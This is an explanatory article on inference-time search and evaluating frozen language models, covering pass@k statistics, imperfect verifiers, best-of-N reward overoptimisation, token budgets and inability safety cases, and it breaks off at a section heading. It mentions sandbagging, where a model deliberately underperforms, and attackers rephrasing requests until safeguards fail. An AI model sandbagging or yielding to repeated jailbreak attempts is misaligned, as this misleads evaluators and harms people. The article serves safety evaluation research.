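# Inference-time search and the evaluation of frozen models

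## Frozen models, inference-time search and what an evaluation claims

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each new token depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. A model is frozen once developers stop training it and keep its weights fixed. Any later improvement in its performance comes from changes in how it is run.

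The operator of a frozen model decides how much text it may produce, how many times to start it on the same problem, which of its answers to keep and what tools to connect to it. Inference means running a trained model, and inference-time search means using extra computation at that stage to find better outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the practice as widespread among developers. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an early essay on the consequences for policy, cites work in which ten times more computation at inference often helped about as much as three to ten times more in pre-training, the first long stage of training. That ratio is a rule of thumb, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the gains depend on the task and the search method.

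Search complicates the evaluation of frozen models because evaluators run a model on a set of tasks before release, with limited money and time, while users can later run the same weights for as long as they are willing to pay. The evaluators' score measures what the model did with one particular amount of search, but people who rely on the score usually want to know what anyone could get the model to do.

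### Looking for a flaw in a program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of inference-time search. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to look for unknown security flaws in widely used software. They essentially asked the model to find a vulnerability in a given program.

In a single run, the model reads the source code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and revises it. The model finishes by reporting a bug or concluding that none exists. Every step uses tokens, and evaluators usually set a token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model may read and write in one attempt. If the budget is small, the run may end after the first wrong guess, before the model has room to recover. A model can take in only so much text at once,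 so very long runs need an extra step. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the text grew too long, and continue from the summary.

Instead of lengthening a run, one can start again. Models normally choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same task diverge, and one may find what the other missed. Running the same model on the same task several times independently is repeated sampling. Its usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which had sat in the code for 27 years, cost under $50. The smaller figure is a little misleading, as they point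 out, since nobody could have known beforehand which run to pay for. (The $20,000 did also buy several dozen other findings.)

A thousand runs produce many reports, and someone has to separate the real flaws from the false ones. That is easier here because a tool named AddressSanitizer detects when a program touches memory it should not, so it can check each claimed flaw of this type. A tool that checks whether an output is correct is called a verifier. Unit tests for code and proof checkers in mathematics are also verifiers. The team had earlier sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by an older model, and all 112 turned out to be real.

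Many tasks have no such check, so developers use a reward model, a trained model that scores outputs and can err. In best-of-N, they draw N outputs and keep the one that a scorer rates highest. The Anthropic team also used a fallible judge, though not a reward model in the narrow sense. A final copy of the same model read each report and decided whether the bug was real and interesting. The reliability of such a judge has to be measured. Human contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

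The scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools, memory, prompts and loop of steps. In the OpenBSD work, it consisted of an isolated container holding the program and its source, a way for the model to run commands, and a procedure for dividing the search among runs. The model first ranked every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. The team then pointed separate runs at separate files, starting with the most promising. The thousand runs therefore had different starting points, and the scaffold contributed to the result along with repetition. In practice, people nearly always combine the methods.

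Evaluators also have to choose between longer runs and more runs, because a run twice as long uses about as much compute as two runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports experiments in which agents (models that act through tools over many steps) kept improving with more tokens. Past a certain length, though, starting fresh independent sessions helped more than continuing the old one.

A compute curve plots a model's measured performance against the computation spent running it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, argues in *More compute, more capability* that evaluators should report this curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. Some curves rise much more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million increased scores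 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions, raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points.

Measures that look like fixed facts about a model also depend on how many tokens it can use. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. AISI estimated that one recent model's time horizon at an 80% success rate on short cybersecurity tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million.

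### Capability and safety properties

Finding a bug is a capability, something a model either can or can't do given enough help. Evaluators also measure safety properties, which concern how a model behaves when it could do something else, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests, resists manipulation and answers truthfully. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* draws a similar distinction between skills and propensities, but acknowledges that the line is hard to draw precisely. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives a practical reason to measure the two separately. A developer planning for later, stronger models needs to know whether the current model lacks a dangerous ability even before anyone adds safeguards, or has the ability and reliably refuses to use it.

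How much search matters depends on who is searching. Someone looking for a flaw to exploit, with a verifier to check each attempt, needs only one success in 1,000 runs, and the 999 failures cost only money. Similarly, someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep rephrasing the request until the model complies. The matching measure is attack success at N attempts (ASR@N), the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once in N tries. A model that refuses 99 times in 100 looks safe to anyone who asks once, but someone with a script can expect about ten answers from a thousand tries, if the tries are independent. This is a practical concern for current safeguards, since AISI reports having found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

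An ordinary user, by contrast, asks once or twice and reads whatever comes back, so the model's typical output matters most, including how often it states a falsehood or leans on a stereotype. The best of a hundred answers is of little use to a person who cannot tell which one it is. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to each question and normally credited the best one. In a secondary analysis of runs where the models received no feedback on whether they were right, the researchers credited the first or last answer instead, and solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Crediting the best answer therefore measures what the model can produce but overstates the quality of what a patient would have read.

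Attackers often have no verifier, which limits what they gain from search. A person who asks for a dangerous recipe and cannot judge the result gains less from a hundred versions of it than a hacker who can see whether an exploit works. Scaffolding also matters outside of attacks, because a product's scaffold stands between the model and every user and can shift the typical output as well as the best one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests for this shift by comparing a model that answers directly with the same model inside several scaffolds, including one in which a second copy reviews each answer for safety and accuracy. The measurements include a standard test of social bias and questions of fact.

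### Why a failure proves less than a success

When a model solves a task, the evaluator learns that it can, unless the solution was in the training data, the scoring was faulty, or the model guessed. The Anthropic team turned to undiscovered flaws partly because a model cannot remember a bug that nobody has found. An evaluator can also look into a suspicious success by reading what the model did.

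A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or the evaluator may have run it badly. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published guidelines for telling these apart. METR classes a failure as spurious if a small fix would remove it on almost any task, for example when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or when the model submits an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. But a real failure does not necessarily show that the model is incapable of the task, since METR includes some failures that a better scaffold might fix if someone did the work to build it. METR also describes its recommendations as informed guesses.

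A model that fails because its token budget is too small looks the same as one that can't do the task. AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model it tested finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. Tight caps used to be reasonable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, many older models lost track of their work and stopped improving early, so a larger budget mostly added cost. On cyber tasks, that changed with models released from about November 2025.

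Failures are still evidence. Failure over many attempts, with a large budget and in several scaffolds, is a much better reason to doubt a model's ability than a single failure. The HealthBench curve flattened early for all six models tested, which is informative, though McFadyen and colleagues add that a different scaffold might have changed it.

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's capabilities. An elicitation gap, a phrase METR used in its example protocol for evaluations, is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what others could get from the same model. Evaluators cannot determine the size of this gap from their own results, because it depends on methods they did not try. METR's remedy is to have another team try to beat the score afterwards.

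Search is one source of such gaps, and evaluators often mix it with another, fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a different model and is not search. Yet *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes fine-tuning in its most demanding standard of elicitation, alongside better prompts, tools and scaffolds. The paper also separates ordinary lack of effort from sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. More tokens and more attempts address lack of effort, but they may not help at all if the model is sandbagging.

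### Safety cases and inability arguments

Elicitation gaps matter most when a developer uses a model's failure on an evaluation as a reason to release it. The developer can set out that reasoning formally in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, but those for AI remain a work in progress. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of those older industries.

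In the inability argument of a safety case, a developer claims that a model cannot do a dangerous thing even when users try. A developer can instead accept that the model has the ability and argue that safeguards would stop any misuse, as in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), or that the model would consistently decline. Goemans and colleagues regard inability as the simplest and best understood of these arguments, and in 2024 they wrote that developers were largely relying on it, whether or not they said so. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that the inability argument will fail in the long run, because models that keep improving will cross capability thresholds.

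Goemans and colleagues apply the argument to cyberattacks. The developer wants to claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the developer picks the easiest route to harm, such as a technically minded amateur using the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then replaces the real activity with proxy tasks, here security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text, and sets the score that would signal danger. If the model scores below that threshold, the developer infers that it would not enable the real activity, and therefore that it poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

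Each step in this argument can fail, and search mainly threatens the last one. A low score supports the conclusion only if the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, an assumption the template states explicitly. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker. A modest attempt may be enough for an amateur, while a well-funded group calls for the best known methods. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the evaluators must be about as good as users at finding dangerous strategies, and that the inability must last as long as the model is in use. The second condition is hard to meet when anyone can download the weights because, as Redwood Research observes, the evaluators are then standing in for everyone who will ever improve a scaffold.

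In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers raise a broader objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims. They object that the evaluations observe behaviour on specific tasks, whereas the safety claim is about what the model is unable to do. They do not think behavioural tests alone can support that claim for a high-stakes decision. Whether this objection defeats inability arguments or only means they need a safety margin depends on the size of the gap between what evaluators measure and what later users obtain through search, and on how that gap varies across tasks and models. The same facts determine how much further search a safety case has to assume.

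## Theory: what more attempts and better selection can change

Suppose that a frozen model solves a certain task with probability p each time someone runs it, and that no run affects another. One run fails with probability 1 − p, so N runs all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

This is pass@k with N in place of k, and it also applies to repeated attempts at a harmful request. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) compared the formula with data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and found the predicted exponential pattern on individual problems and requests.

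While N is much smaller than 1/p, the chance of success is close to Np, so doubling the attempts nearly doubles it. The chance reaches about 63% at N = 1/p and 95% at N = 3/p. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming tasks that the model Codex solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at the task with p = 0.17 give an 84% chance of success. At p = 0.005, reaching 95% takes about 600 attempts.

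Evaluators do not know p and have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. If they make exactly k runs and record whether any succeeded, the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 samples per task, counted the c correct ones and computed, for k up to 100,

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true pass@k, because k samples picked at random from n independent ones are themselves k independent samples.

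Substituting the observed success rate c/n for p in the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. If one sample in 200 is correct, substituting p = 0.5% gives a pass@100 of 39%. The unbiased estimate is 50%, because a random half of the 200 samples includes the correct one half the time. The bias arises because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, so guessing p too low raises the failure probability by more than guessing it equally too high lowers it. Both n and k must also count separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using n for the number of test cases run on a single attempt.

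### Why the average score is not enough

Two sets of tasks can have the same average score on one attempt and respond very differently to a thousand. Imagine 100 tasks that a model solves with p = 0.1% each, and another 100 of which ten have p = 1% and ninety have p = 0. The average is 0.1% in both cases. The formula gives these expected numbers of solved tasks:

| Attempts per task | All 100 tasks at p = 0.1% | Ten tasks at p = 1%, ninety at zero |
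|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

An evaluator who stopped at 100 attempts would see a modest difference that could easily be due to chance. For a given average p, repeated sampling solves the most tasks when every task has the same p. Any spread in p lowers the total, because extra attempts are wasted on tasks the model has already solved.

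The effect is large in real data. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates for each problem imply that ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

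The spread of success probabilities across tasks can even reverse a ranking of methods. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical case with three tasks. One method solves them with probability 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On one attempt the averages are 53% and 13%, but the second method is ahead from 11 attempts onwards because none of its probabilities is as low as 0.001. At 20 attempts it leads by about 84% to 67%. At large N, the curve depends mostly on how many tasks have a very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues show that if p follows a Beta distribution across tasks, the average success rate approaches 100% as a power of N, much more slowly than the rate on any single task.

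### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose now that evaluators run a model 100 times on one dangerous task and it never succeeds. The estimate of pass@k is zero for every k up to 100, but p may not be zero. To find out how large it could be, take the value at which 100 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

This is the 95% upper confidence bound on p. For n failures it is roughly 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, which stressed that seeing no adverse events does not justify concluding that there is no risk.

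If p is at the bound and a user then makes another 100 attempts, the same equation gives a 5% probability that all of them fail, and so a 95% chance of at least one success. However many failures the evaluators collect, that record alone is compatible with a 95% chance of success for someone who makes the same number of attempts.

A forecast of further attempts depends on prior beliefs about p, so an upper bound alone can't provide one. If someone initially considered every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after 100 failures they would put the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts at about 50%. Someone with good reason to think the task is far beyond the model would put it much lower, but that reason would have to come from evidence other than the 100 failures.

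Getting strong assurance by counting failures takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that a user who makes N attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, evaluators must show that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is below about 0.01/N. That takes about 300N failures in a row, or 30,000 for a user who makes 100 attempts.

Evaluators can learn more from fewer runs by dividing a task into milestones and testing each one from a prepared starting state. If the model must pass four milestones in a row, each with probability p, a single run succeeds with probability p^4, which is far smaller than p. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to results that Phuong and colleagues published in 2024. Two of Google's Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper".

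What we can infer from this record about later use depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Let B be the number of attempts, each being one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing is about Bp^4 when p is small. If the agent keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is about (Bp)^4/24, which grows much faster with B. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before the forty failures no longer supported a chance of completion below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if failures erase all progress and 10 if they erase none. A scaffold that saves the agent's progress can therefore remove most of the assurance that evaluators drew from the same runs. Even the limit of 10 holds only if the prepared states resemble those an agent reaches by itself and there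 is no other route to the goal.

### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations assume that p is the same for every attempt and that attempts share no hidden cause of success or failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme counterexample, in which a hidden factor is fixed once for a whole series of attempts and makes them either all succeed or all fail. If the factor is favourable 3% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 3%, the same as for a single attempt, whereas the formula gives 95%.

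A badly worded prompt or a missing tool can play this role in an evaluation. A hundred failures with the same broken set-up are closer to one observation than to a hundred, and are weak evidence of what will happen when a user fixes it. Changing the model does not guarantee independent failures either, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. If their failures had been independent, mixing the two would have added about 5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 1.6.

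Dependence between attempts can also help the searcher. An agent that passes notes from one attempt to the next may raise p over time. A scaffold can make attempts deliberately different so that they don't keep repeating the same mistake, as the Anthropic team did when it pointed separate runs at separate files. When attempts are dependent, the usual estimator is slightly biased, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* acknowledges of its own method, which generates a batch of samples together.

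The value of p is also not fixed for a given model. It depends, for instance, on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety helps when there are many attempts. Evaluators who tune a model's settings for one attempt and then extrapolate to many may understate what a user could get by tuning them for many.

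### Accepting answers with an imperfect check

Chen and colleagues point out that measuring pass@k is like having an oracle choose the answer. Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on programming problems, solved 37.7% of their test problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to choose the answer, but only 44.5% when they chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token.

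Outside such experiments, a verifier may accept wrong answers. Let t be the probability that it accepts a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A given answer is correct and accepted with probability tp, and wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If a model has a p = 0.1% chance of solving a hard task on each attempt, and a verifier accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, about 9% of the accepted answers are correct (0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999)). In 1,000 attempts, the user can expect the verifier to accept one correct answer and about ten wrong ones.

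More attempts do not raise this share. Iyengar proves that if a user submits one accepted answer at random, the chance of submitting a correct answer is this share multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts any answer. In the example, that chance of success is about 1% with ten attempts, about the same as with a perfect verifier. With 100 attempts it is 6%, compared with 10% for a perfect verifier. With 1,000 it is 9%, compared with 63%, and further attempts will not raise it.

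Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A verifier that accepts no wrong answers but rejects half of the correct ones only doubles the number of attempts needed. False acceptances limit the accuracy that resampling can reach, and Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this limit to compare models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. If a weak model's accepted answers are right less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling with that verifier, however large its budget. They also note that tasks which need more attempts tend to be harder and so produce more false acceptances. When wrong answers are penalized, stopping early can be better, and in their coding experiments the best number of attempts was often below ten.

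Checking the same answer several times may not help much, since a judge that wrongly accepts an answer once tends to accept it again. Iyengar shows that a majority vote over repeated checks raises the ceiling only if it increases the acceptance rate of correct answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how many candidates the user can try. The verifier in the example cut 1,000 candidates to about eleven. An attacker who can try all eleven exploits on a copy of the target gets nearly the full benefit of the search, but one who has a single chance will probably fail.

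### Choosing the highest score

Best-of-N with a reward model ranks answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, and returning the top-ranked answer changes the distribution of outputs that the user sees. Researchers usually measure this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the selected outputs, of the logarithm of each output's probability after selection divided by its probability before.

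To calculate it, rank each possible output by the fraction u of the model's outputs that score lower. For one random output, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N outputs ranks below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by N·u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

log N − (N − 1)/N

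With natural logarithms and N = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6. At N = 1,000 it is only 5.9. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Always choosing 1 moves the distribution by only log 2, about 0.7, however large N is. The bound is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples, as with long texts.

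A small divergence can still do harm if the score is wrong. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for the first time with any precision. Human ratings were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then picked the best of N answers according to a small model and looked at the score from the large one. With d as the square root of the divergence, the large model's score followed

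d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it held when they went on to 60,000.

Part of the explanation is that a high score can come from quality or from luck. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Average quality therefore still rises with the score, so this kind of noise cannot explain why quality eventually falls. For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse among the highest-scoring answers.

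Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show how this can happen. Suppose that correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the higher average usually wins. With many, the top score comes from the far end of one of the two distributions, and the more spread-out one reaches further. For normal distributions, the wrong answers catch up at around

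N = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the ranking reverses at about 260 samples. If the standard deviations differ by 0.2, it reverses at about 270,000. An evaluator would have trouble predicting the reversal from a small test, because a slight error in measuring the spread can change the predicted number of samples a thousandfold.

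Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar result without assuming normal distributions. They show that best-of-N falls short of a good set of answers by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as √N times the reward model's root-mean-square error on the language model's ordinary outputs. To see why the square root appears, suppose the reward model is accurate on 99% of outputs and overrates the remaining 1% by a full point. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.1. But a hundred samples will probably include an overrated output, and best-of-N will tend to choose it, making the error on the chosen output a full point, or √100 × 0.1. Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow this way in some cases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large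 Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which further selection distorts the output without improving it.

The decline comes from the selection rule, though, and a more careful user can avoid it. Huang and colleagues propose a method that accepts candidates at random, with a probability that rises with their score, instead of always taking the top one. A separate setting limits how strongly the method favours high scores, and the method's guaranteed level of quality does not fall as N grows. It still can't make up for information that the reward model lacks. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), achievable performance grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the permitted divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. So when an evaluator's best-of-N curve flattens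 or falls, the scorer may be the cause, and a user with a better scorer could get more from the same model.

### Could unlimited sampling make any model capable of anything?

As N grows, 1 − (1 − p)^N approaches 1 for every p above zero. A language model typically gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so one might object that any model can produce any text if sampled long enough, and that no inability argument can be true.

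The premise is often literally false, because developers commonly exclude the least likely tokens from sampling. Chen and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step, which gives many texts a probability of exactly zero. A user who controls the sampling can remove this restriction, so the more important reply is about cost. The OpenBSD search cost roughly $20 a run. At that price, a 63% chance of success costs $20,000 if p is one in a thousand and $20 billion if p is one in a billion. If a solution requires 500 particular tokens and the model gives each a 50% chance, p is about 3 × 10^−151, and no fall in prices will make the search affordable. Usually many texts would count as solutions and their probabilities add up, but p can still shrink very fast with length. An inability argument only needs p to be so small that success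 is unlikely in the number of attempts anyone will make.

Selection does not remove this limit. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, so best-of-100 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to at most one in ten million. Huang and colleagues prove a more general limit for imperfect reward models. If the only good answer has a small probability p and the reward model's typical error is ε, there are cases in which every selection method falls short by at least a quarter of ε/√p, however much computation it uses.

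The objection is stronger when the searcher can check partial progress. Suppose a task has four steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. The probability of getting all four right in a single run is one in 100 million. But if a verifier can confirm each step and the scaffold saves it, the searcher needs about 100 attempts per step, or 400 in total. A task that looks hopeless in complete runs may therefore be feasible with relatively few attempts, and testing only complete runs does not rule this out.

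Someone also has to recognise the correct answer. A user with 1,000 answers, one of them correct, and no way to tell them apart will pick the right one 0.1% of the time, which is no better than asking once. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, helps only if that answer is correct. In Iyengar's data from MATH, it levelled off near 43% accuracy even though at least one sample was correct on 98% of the problems. A program that types random letters would eventually write a proof of any provable theorem, but a reader or a proof checker would have to find it, and nobody would credit the program with mathematical ability.

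An output can do harm without anyone recognizing or selecting it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) observes that large-scale use can make low-probability events certain to happen eventually. If a model gives dangerously wrong medical advice once in ten million conversations, a billion conversations will produce about a hundred cases, even though no user was searching for them.

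## Experiments that raise the token budget

The formula for repeated attempts does not apply to a single longer run. An agent may learn from its wrong guesses and be more likely to succeed in its second hour than in its first, or it may settle on a bad idea and keep using tokens on it. Evaluators can only find out whether the extra time helps by letting models continue and counting how many more tasks they solve.

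### Fifty million tokens on cyber tasks

AISI and Irregular published such a test in March 2026. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is a single step in which the model acts and sees the result. Both condensed the earlier history of long runs.

Both older and newer models solved more tasks with larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. By July, AISI had given its latest models more than 100 million tokens, and they scored higher still.

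In AISI's experiments, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points each. The first doubling takes 2 million extra tokens per attempt, while doubling again from 50 million would take another 50 million for the same 5 points.

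Single attempts were still cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. Irregular's averages ranged from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Repeated attempts raise the total, but at AISI's average, five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost only about $3,500 per model.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a small budget almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. Cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for an attacker who doesn't care which target they compromise. It is less useful for judging a model's maximum capability, because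 someone who wants one particular target may be willing to pay well above the minimum.

The study had enough runs to show that budgets matter, but AISI says it had too few to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although the difference between older and newer models in similar scaffolds suggests that the model matters. The study covered only cyber tasks, and AISI mentions METR results suggesting that the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks.

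### The same method on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues applied the method to other fields. Their main experiment tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five benchmarks were TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam, and the hard part of HealthBench. The researchers also reused AISI's data from ten models on 71 small hacking puzzles and from five models on the 20-hour simulated network attack called The Last Ones.

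Every model had the same simple scaffold and attempted each task of the main experiment ten times. Summaries replaced older text once it exceeded 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run. Half of the runs confirmed only that the answer had been saved, while the rest also gave feedback on whether it was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. In both cases, the scaffold then prompted the model to refine the answer or try something substantially different. If several answers in a row had the same content, a second model detected this and ended the run.

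McFadyen and colleagues compared performance at these budgets with performance at the limits typical of published evaluations. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, assuming that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget.

| Benchmark | Typical published limit | Limit in the experiment | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
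|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's average gain was almost as small as HealthBench's, but its budget rose by only 37%, and relative to that increase its gain is closer to FrontierMath's. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, by the researchers' criterion of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million. The flat result on SWE-Bench Pro is better supported because the budget nearly doubled there. Gains also varied widely on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where the spread around the mean gain is almost as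 large as the gain itself.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a larger token budget not helping, but the models used little of that budget. Without feedback, every run ended because the model had started to repeat itself before reaching the token limit. With feedback, 99.5% ended that way. The models had no tools, so they could not use the extra tokens to look anything up. The experiment therefore supports the narrow conclusion that models answering medical questions from memory soon run out of new answers.

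None of these curves could have shown harm from running longer, because each run is scored on its best answer, even if the model later discards that answer.

### A 25% gain and a 1-point gain

In July 2026, AISI stated that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points, but these are measured from higher starting budgets. McFadyen and colleagues started at the top of the range of published limits, which is 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, while AISI started near the bottom.

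The 25% is also almost certainly a relative increase. AISI gives a similar figure, about 22%, for mathematics and academic questions. This can't mean 22 percentage points, because McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only about 12 points on either benchmark over a range at least as wide. Average success on the two software benchmarks was about 67% at the largest budgets, so a relative gain of 25% would be about 13 points. Most of the improvement on software tasks therefore comes somewhere between 1 million tokens and the largest published limits.

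The fairer comparison depends on the published score. TerminalBench limits the time for each task, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so the lower starting point is more realistic for most of its tasks, and a gain of 1.3 points understates what a patient user could add to a leaderboard score. Readers often can't tell which case applies, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for the seven benchmarks did not disclose a token limit.

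### Feedback that an attacker may lack

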